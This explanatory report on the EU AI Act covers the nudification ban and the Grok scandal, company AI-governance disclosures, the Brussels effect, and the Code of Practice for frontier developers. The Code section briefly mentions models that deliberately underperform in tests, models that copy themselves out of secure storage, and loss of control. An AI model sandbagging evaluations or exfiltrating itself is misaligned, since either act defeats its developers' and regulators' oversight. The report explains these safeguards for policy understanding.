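Outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies have made that choice. A vendor that removes a feature does not have to announce or register the change, and an employer that decides against buying a product leaves no public trace. The authorities began enforcing the Act only in August 2026, 18 months after the bans took effect. A shortage of public cases would therefore not show that the ban had failed.

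Not every withdrawal is an effect of the ban. In June 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its face-analysis service that inferred emotions. Its stated reasons included the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

### How nudification joined the list

The effects of the newest ban are easier to observe, because journalists tested some of the products on the day it took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) covers non-consensual AI-generated sexual and intimate content, and child sexual abuse material. A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of someone into a realistic nude.

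Nudification apps had spread for years and caused repeated scandals, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer on the German news site netzpolitik.org. But Grok, xAI's chatbot, attracted the most public attention. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress people in photos, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and X spread at 23,000 or more.

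The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to make the AI Act easier for businesses. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) then pressed for a ban on nudification apps, which Parliament included in its amendments in March 2026, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Negotiators agreed on the package, including the ban, in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the ban to the outrage over Grok.

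The European Union cites the widespread use of these systems since 2024 as a reason for the change. They had already harmed many people, including politicians. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. That is about one in six female MEPs, but the figure includes traces such as search results for deleted pages. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight MEPs, all women.

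### What the ban covers

The ban applies to realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It also applies to child sexual abuse material, even if the child is entirely synthetic.

A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. The table applies these tests to some products that depict adults.

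| Product | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website for undressing people in uploaded photos | Yes, unless it reliably obtains their consent | This is its intended purpose |
| General image generator that undresses people on request | Yes | The result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| The same generator with up-to-date safeguards, corrected when users get around them | No | The safeguards are adequate |
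| Virtual fitting room that never shows intimate parts | No | It does not produce the banned material |
| Generator of cartoon nudes | No | The images are not realistic |

For the provider of a general image generator, this ban works much like a continuing duty. Under the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Because the state of the art advances and users find new ways around safeguards, the provider needs staff who keep testing and correcting the system.

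Testing can be legally risky because deliberately generating child sexual abuse material is normally a crime. The Omnibus treats tests of a system's compliance as legitimate where national law provides a defence for them.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards for product photos does not break it, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident.

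Models that anyone can download and alter are harder to regulate, because their developers lose control of them on release. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. According to Köver, it feared that making developers liable for every misuse would hamper research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final rules partly address this concern by making anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model responsible for the result as a new system.

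### Who enforces it

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The Commission published its draft guidelines the day the ban took effect, so companies had to prepare without them. It is taking comments on the draft until 8 January 2027.

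National authorities are not equally ready to enforce the ban. Köver reports that Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. In late November, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only about five months before the ban began.

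*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that small companies face the lower of the Act's two maximum fines. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most 7% of turnover, or €140,000, and an EU authority may struggle to collect even that from an operator abroad.

### What the nudification sites did

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the tenth site, which was under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ban may be the reason, since an operator under an EU country's law is easier to fine,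 but sites also close for other reasons.

The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. Under the Omnibus, a system intended for such images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox is unlikely to be enough, because it records only what the uploader claims.

Mantzarlis also uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the person without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ban does not cover these images because the person did not exist, but the test suggests that the sites made little effort to check for consent. He argues that regulators will need to see how the sites process uploads, or allow tests with real photos donated for the purpose.

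### What xAI and other large companies did

OpenAI and Google were already blocking requests for nude or sexual images of people before the ban began. Köver notes that users can get around these blocks. Whether the companies are then breaking the ban depends on how easily and repeatedly users can do this, and on how the companies respond when they find out.

xAI announced technical limits on Grok's image generation in January 2026. In June, however, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which cites an investigation by *Wired*. Guides to evading the limits were also circulating publicly. It is unclear whether xAI changed Grok again for the December deadline.

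xAI has also fought a similar ban in the United States, where its legal challenge stopped Minnesota's law before it took effect, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026).

Vergnolle describes weak governance behind the Grok scandal. Press reports based on internal documents put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three of the required yearly reports, but none mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

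### Which pressure changed what

xAI announced its limits in January, two months before Parliament adopted its amendments and four months before negotiators agreed on the ban. The public outcry is a more likely cause than the ban. Existing law may have contributed too, since the Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act and xAI faces lawsuits. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the documents for its stock market listing, according to Clubic. That figure shows that the matter had reached the company's disclosures to investors, but it does not isolate the AI Act.

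On the day the ban began, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. If an app now disappears from a store, the reason could be the ban, these questions or the store's own rules, so the causes will be hard to separate here too. The websites Mantzarlis examined don't need an app store, but they rely on companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate. Shultz and colleagues want such suppliers, including payment firms and web hosts, to have legal duties of their own.

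Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another provision or should have enforced the laws it had. X's risk reports support her point, because the Digital Services Act already applied to X when the scandal happened. But that law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms, while Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small sites, many of them offshore. They also object that the older rules apply only after someone has made the image and depend on victims to find and report it. The new ban applies to toolmakers of any size.

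The effect of the EU's nudification ban should become easier to measure over the coming months. If nudification sites block only EU visitors, EU law will be the likely reason. If they close everywhere at once, a supplier's decision or a prosecution elsewhere could explain it equally well.

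## What 3,000 companies disclose about AI governance

The bans affect fairly few products, so researchers need data on many companies to find out whether a tiered law changes them more widely. The largest dataset comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) gives the first results, for 2,972 companies. Two-fifths report that their board or a committee oversees AI, far fewer report working controls, and about 7% cite the AI Act.

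### How the Initiative collected its data

The Initiative favoured large companies in sectors it judged high-risk for workers and human rights. It aimed to take about 60% of the sample from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and added companies that investors nominated. The final sample includes 1,279 companies from Asia, 676 from Europe outside the UK and 600 from North America.

A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages to answer a questionnaire. It could record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly, and incomplete or ambiguous statements counted as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries through a survey.

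A company may have a practice even if its answer is missing. A bank, for example, may assess every AI system it uses and publish nothing about it. A positive answer shows only that the company says it has the practice, since nobody inspected its systems. Fowler, who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% of companies do not conduct any impact assessment of AI, but the Foundation's data show only that these companies do not report one.

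### From 2,972 companies to 96

The Initiative's best-known finding is that the AI Act is the framework companies cite most often, including many outside the EU. The numbers behind it are small:

| Group | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,972 |
| Cite a formal AI governance framework | 13% of the sample | about 390 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% of those citing a framework | about 205 |
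| Cite the AI Act and have headquarters outside the EU | 47% of those citing the Act | about 96 |

The 47% comes from Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), which reports a further analysis by the Foundation. The 96 companies make up about 3% of the sample.

One page of the Foundation's report gives the share of companies citing a framework as 28.7% instead of 13%. The lower figure is almost certainly right. About 44% of companies report an AI strategy, and about 27% of those cite a framework, or about 12% of the sample. For the share to reach 28.7%, many companies without a strategy would also have to cite a framework, which is unlikely.

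Among the companies that cite a framework, 12% name the NIST framework and 10% the ISO standards. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies treat the AI Act as the "gold standard" and are more likely to follow a framework when it is legally binding. But companies in the EU have to obey the Act, so its lead over voluntary frameworks partly reflects which companies the law covers.

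It is also unclear what citing the Act commits a company to. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2025, the year the report covers, so a company that said it followed them was at most describing its preparations.

Companies also mention the Act to warn shareholders that it may cost them money. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* reports that several American companies named the Act in their 10-Ks, the annual reports that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator. Roblox, for example, told investors how large the fines could be. Such warnings give little information about how a company governs AI.

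### More oversight than controls

The table sets the Initiative's figures for general oversight beside its figures for the controls that staff would use from day to day.

| What companies report | Share | Companies (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,300 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,190 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 920 |
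| Any impact assessment | 28% | 836 |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% | 460 |
| A policy that people oversee AI systems | 12.4% | 370 |
| Controls against bias | 9% | 270 |
| A register of AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 70 |

Many more of these companies disclose board oversight of AI than human oversight of their AI systems. The AI Act leaves the board's role largely to the company but will require people to oversee high-risk systems. If companies were adjusting their disclosures to the Act's main duties, more would probably mention human oversight. However, many may have no high-risk systems, and the duty has not yet begun.

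Part of the gap probably exists because some practices are easier to disclose than others. A company can announce in one sentence of its annual report that the risk committee now covers AI, whereas a register of models is an internal document that few outsiders ask to see. The gap in what companies actually do could therefore be smaller than the gap in what they disclose.

The Initiative's method may well miss some controls, including bias audits. Only 2% of the companies that report controls against bias mention a third-party audit, which is about five companies in the whole sample. In New York City, Cornell students found 18 published bias audits among 391 employers, though that sample differs from the Initiative's.

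Even so, the low figures are a concern where companies use AI for sensitive purposes. About 15% of the sample, or 447 companies, say they use AI in human resources, where many uses will be high-risk under the Act. Only 7.4% of these companies, about 33, say they consult their diversity staff about AI projects. A board that oversees AI without a register of models may not know which hiring tools the company uses.

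### The two forms of the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that the rest of the world follows. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) distinguishes the *de facto* form, in which companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere, from the *de jure* form, in which other governments copy EU rules into their own law.

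Companies are most likely to apply EU rules everywhere when they cannot easily give up the EU market and when maintaining a separate EU version costs more than following one standard worldwide. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global business, and it influenced privacy laws in California and Brazil.

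These conditions hold for only some AI products. A developer that trains one large model for the whole world cannot easily document and test only the European part of it. But the maker of a CV-sorting tool could give European customers extra logs and a better override button and leave them out of the version it sells in Texas.

In 2022, two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would have a *de facto* effect, meaning that multinational companies would also offer some EU-compliant AI products outside the EU. Crum describes them as particularly confident and contrasts them with Engler, who in the same year expected companies to differ greatly in how far they could separate their EU business from the rest.

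Governments have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a commentary from an American think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both efforts had stalled by the time it was published. Peru had passed laws that echo the Act, and Norway, which belongs to the EU's single market, was adopting it directly. Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore had all chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's AI Basic Act borrows the EU's language of risk, but it requires no outside inspection before sale and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Colorado's law, which also resembled the EU's, never took effect.

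Sceptics give several explanations. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that governments now see AI as a race and want models trained on their own languages and data, so they are less willing to follow foreign rules. CEPA points to the Act's complexity and the cost of its pre-sale checks. Crum thinks AI is too uncertain for any one government to set the standard and expects regulators to learn from each other's experiments instead. He also argues that the Act is open-ended and largely procedural, so it gives others less to copy than the GDPR did.

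Most of this criticism concerns governments. Companies could still follow EU rules in countries that never adopt them, and the 96 companies might be evidence of this.

### What the 96 companies have in common with the prediction

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, treats the Foundation's analysis as evidence that the effect is returning. It reports that more of the non-EU companies citing the Act come from the United States than from any other country. Euronews goes further and says the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act.

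That description leaves out the Act's legal reach beyond the EU, and large American companies often have European customers. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this reach as one kind of Brussels effect but distinguishes it from others adopting the rules by choice. Euronews also gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, although the Digital Omnibus had postponed them three days before the article appeared.

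*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, offers a more exact way to sort such companies. It distinguishes four kinds of exposure:

- Legal: the Act applies to the organisation itself.
- Contractual: an EU client or parent company writes requirements into an agreement.
- Market access: the organisation has to meet those requirements to win or keep EU business.
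- Reputational or supervisory: customers, investors or regulators worry about its use of AI, even if it is unclear whether the Act applies.

The published figures do not separate companies that the Act binds directly from those that follow it only because of a contract. The Act applies directly to a Californian software company that sells a hiring tool in France, while a Nairobi outsourcing firm that handles data for a German bank may be exposed only through its contract. Both might cite the Act, and the figures for the 96 companies would not distinguish them.

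About 109 of the companies that cite the Act are in the EU, and the sample contains at most 676 EU companies, so at least about 16% of the EU companies cite it. Outside the EU, the share is at most about 4%. The Act therefore has a much stronger influence on what companies publish inside the EU than outside it.

Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction remains untested. They predicted what companies would sell in different countries, but the Initiative recorded which frameworks companies cite. A company can cite the AI Act in its global policy and still give only its European customers the protections the Act requires.

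Research on the GDPR shows how to test this. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared visits made from different countries to the same 525 websites. Visits from Germany and Spain produced, on average, 50.5% fewer connections to tracking companies than visits from outside the EU. About 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in every country, but many others showed one mainly in the EU. The study calls this second pattern a "Brussels shield" because it protects only people in the EU.

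Even the GDPR, the standard example of the Brussels effect, changed many websites only for European visitors, so a mention of the AI Act in a policy document is weak evidence that a company treats customers elsewhere any better. An equivalent study of AI would compare the same hiring tool as sold in Germany and in Texas, including its logs, its instructions and the means of overriding a ranking.

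### Other reasons for better governance

Large technology companies may both cite the Act and govern AI well without one causing the other. In the Initiative's sample, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion report an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. About 34% of communication services companies cite a framework, but only 3% of energy companies do. Large companies in technology-heavy sectors tend to use AI more, employ more compliance staff and face more questions from customers. Investors also ask questions, and ten that together manage $1.2 trillion encourage companies to take part in the Initiative.

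The controls also tend to occur together. Of the 836 companies that report an impact assessment, 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the remaining companies. Some companies evidently do, or at least disclose, much more than others. If those companies are also more likely to cite the AI Act, citing it may only be a sign that a company was already careful.

Some of what the Initiative counts as AI governance comes from older law. Data protection assessments are the most common type of assessment, at 18% of companies, compared with 7% for human rights assessments. The GDPR has required assessments of risky data processing since 2018. Companies with a dedicated resource for AI governance most often named their data protection officer, a post the GDPR requires many organisations to have.

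Companies in the UK and the rest of Europe disclose safeguards for workers affected by AI more often than companies in Latin America, Africa or Asia. The UK is outside the EU and has no general AI law, so employment and data protection law probably explain part of the difference.

Companies may also cite the Act for commercial reasons. Crum notes that regulation can help AI companies by making customers trust their products, so a vendor outside the EU might advertise that it follows the Act even where it doesn't have to. The Act would then have influenced the vendor's marketing and perhaps its product. This would be a genuine Brussels effect, but outsiders would still need to check whether the product had changed.

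Staff training would be a good point of comparison between similar companies inside and outside the Act's reach, because the literacy duty has applied to ordinary companies since February 2025. The Initiative found that 31% of all companies report AI training and 12% offer structured training across the organisation. Faster growth in training among the companies the Act covers would be better evidence of the law's effect than the number of citations.

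### Comparisons over time

No published study appears to make that comparison for AI governance. The closest evidence comes from annual reports, for which company boards are accountable. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK.

| Year of publication | Reports that mention an AI risk | Reports with substantive disclosure of an AI risk |
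|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the British figures barely changed in the following year. They tripled in 2024, in the first full round of reports after the release of ChatGPT. EU legislators agreed on the Act during the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show which event caused the increase. ChatGPT is the more likely cause, because these companies faced no domestic AI law, and competition, cybersecurity and technical failure each appeared in more reports than regulation did. British companies are an imperfect comparison group, however, because those with EU customers may have responded to the Act.

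Most of the growth was in general statements. Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive if it describes how the harm would arise and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act by a certain date. In 2025 only 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned an AI risk met this standard. Companies may have little to report, or may fear that details will expose them to lawsuits.

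The rules for annual reports also appear to affect disclosure. In 2025, 58% of reports from companies on London's main market mentioned an AI risk, against 6% on AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter governance requirements. Company size could account for much of this difference. The researchers checked the language model against 474 passages that one person had labelled. This is enough to support the broad trend, but the results for finer categories are less reliable.

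A similar rise took place in the United States, which has no general federal AI law. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined American companies' 10-K reports. According to Jaworski and Sutton, the study covered more than 30,000 filings and found that mentions of AI risk grew steeply, while descriptions of what companies were doing about it stayed generic. If disclosure grew in much the same way in Britain and the United States, a rise among EU companies is not enough to show that the Act caused it.

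This weakens the evidence from inside the EU. Irish Examiner's *EU firms disclosing more detail on use of artificial intelligence* covers a yearly analysis of the STOXX Europe 50, an index of Europe's largest listed companies. More of these companies now report AI policies and board oversight, and the article notes that the increase coincides with the Act's implementation. The analysis has no comparison group outside the Act's reach, so disclosure might have increased without the Act.

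Interviews in *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025) give a different impression. Ten of the 11 participants were unfamiliar with the AI Act or had taken no specific measures to comply, and they had noticed no effect on how their companies used AI. The eleventh, a co-founder, kept the Act in mind when working with AI models. The sample is very small, and because the interviews were about energy use and emissions, some participants may not have known what their legal departments were doing.

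*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an IMF study, comes closer to the right design. It compares share prices around the Commission's April 2021 proposal and finds higher returns for companies that both had a deeper presence in the EU and hired AI staff faster. The researchers suggest that investors valued experience with EU regulation. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, which indicates that investors paid attention to the tiers. The study measures investors' expectations, not how companies governed AI, but other researchers could use the same differences in EU presence to study impact assessments or training.

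### Which risks companies acknowledge

Disclosure also shows which harms companies are willing to discuss. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of them. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%).

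Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, 35% the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, and 26% the risk of privacy loss. Only 4% acknowledged the risk of dangerous capabilities, such as deception or an AI system's ability to copy itself. Two companies acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None acknowledged the risk of developers racing at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated this among the most severe risks.

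The pattern was similar among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out some companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice and assess loss of control under it, because several developers of the most capable models were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample.

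Companies could be managing risks that they do not mention. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail to match the measure to a risk. The researchers also point out that the AI Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. It requires them to give technical documentation to regulators and to tell individuals when they are dealing with AI.

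Compulsory public reporting might have more effect. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of climate disclosure, which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to publish the figures. But companies can measure emissions in tonnes, and there is no equivalent unit for the risk that an AI system treats people unfairly or escapes control.

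## The EU Code of Practice and developers of the most capable models

Few large companies publicly mention loss of control, but developers of the most capable models must assess it if they sell in the EU. The AI Act gives little detail on how they should manage such risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail and covers more of a company's internal organisation than the Act does.

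The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

### From a safety framework to an incident report

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments that a developer works through for each new model. Suppose a developer is training a language model that is much better at laboratory biology than the developer's previous model.

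The developer first writes a safety framework that defines tiers for each risk by what a model can do, such as giving a novice workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The framework describes the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when the developer's models will reach the next tier. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level, so the developer has to plan for a more dangerous model than its current one. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and review the framework at least once a year.

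The next step is to identify the systemic risks. The Code defines the four that every signatory must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes them more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
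- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also search for systemic risks that are not on this list. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes, and the concentration of power.

The developer tests the model to analyse the biological risk. The testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe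 the harm is, and may express this in numbers or with a word such as "moderate".

The developer compares the result with its own criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the biology model reaches a tier that needs stronger safeguards, the developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, filter the model's answers or give access only to vetted users. It must then reassess the risk and may go ahead only if the risk is now acceptable. Like the Act's high-risk rules, the Code sets no maximum level of acceptable risk.

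The security commitment covers theft of the model, including by insiders and by the model itself. The threats a developer must plan for include a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

The developer should give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement, and it includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office can let the developer submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the office's approval before putting the model on sale. The developer generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six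 months. It publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

If something goes wrong after release, the developer has between two and 15 days to send a first report, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
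| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the developer has good reason to suspect that its model was involved but has not confirmed it.

### Who answers for the risk inside the company

The eighth commitment concerns corporate governance directly. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, and the Code presumes that a company has done enough if it assigns them as follows:

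| Responsibility | Task | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assess risks and check how the owners manage them | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Report to the board on whether the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

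In the example, the head of research might want to release the biology model before a competitor releases a similar one. She owns the risk because her department creates it. A chief risk officer, who has no product to launch, assesses it separately. The head of internal audit checks whether both followed the framework and reports to the board's risk committee. The release then depends less on the judgement of the person who gains most from it, although the Code does not give the risk officer a veto.

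The Code goes well beyond the Act, which leaves board oversight and internal audit largely to the company. But the Code lets a company choose a different structure if that suits its organisation, and small firms can assign oversight to a single director.

The commitment also requires the company's management bodies to make sure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Governance rules rarely mention computing power, but a risk officer cannot test a large model without it, and the company could otherwise use the same chips to train its next product.

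The last part is risk culture, which the Code describes through examples rather than fixed duties. Staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, and their pay and promotion should not reward excessive risk-taking. Anonymous surveys should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns. The company should remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. An outsider can check whether a policy exists much more easily than whether an engineer would feel safe using it.

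Companies had to design these arrangements without official guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist, appeared on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most needed clarification.

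*Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) compared the Code's governance measures with the documents of eight developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of safety policy, decided on releases, and their decisions then went to the board and to a separate trust. At OpenAI, management could reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group, and a board committee could reverse management's decision. Meta's framework referred to a leadership team without identifying its members. xAI's framework named no oversight body, although xAI has signed this chapter of the Code. The institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

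### Who signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than two dozen for December 2025. Many signatories are small firms whose models are probably below the systemic-risk tier, so the safety chapter does not affect them. The figure of 180 organisations in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) is for a different code, on the labelling of AI content.

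xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories.

A company that has not signed the Code but sells a systemic-risk model in the EU must still meet all the Act's duties for that tier. It also has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to the Code. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

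The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office assumed providers had either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If the office judges non-signatories this way, the Code is a benchmark for them too. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side.

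Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contrasts the Code with the EU's official technical standards, which create a legal presumption of compliance but do not yet exist for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for the whole industry, so the EU's most detailed rules on advanced AI bind only the companies that accept them.

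### How much of the Code was already common practice

Most developers of the best-known models had safety frameworks before the Code existed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many AI companies had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. The Code's effect is therefore the difference between what it requires and what these companies would have done anyway.

One study suggests that the difference between the Code and existing practice is small. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety measures with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The drafters evidently built on practices that part of the industry already claimed to follow.

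But a relevant passage may match only part of a measure, and five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority. The study also covered a draft rather than the final text, and did not assess whether companies would comply.

The second study is less favorable to the companies. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published ratings of 12 companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means it commits the company to the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

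The two results are compatible, because a practice can have precedents at five companies and still be missing at the others. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% but the median was 20%. The arrangements in the Code's eighth commitment are therefore feasible, since companies had adopted many of them, though no company had adopted all of them.

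Several of SaferAI's criteria correspond closely to something in the Code, so they show where it required more than companies had promised:

| The Code | The 12 frameworks in SaferAI's assessment |
|---|---|
| Clear rules for deciding whether to release a model | Ten scored 50% or more |
| A process for finding risks beyond the four named ones | All scored 10% or less |
| An estimate of each risk's probability and severity | None published such scores for its risk scenarios |
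| An executive who monitors risk and does not run research or products | Eight scored 0% for having a risk officer; only Anthropic scored above 25% |
| Internal audit or an equivalent | Seven scored 0% |
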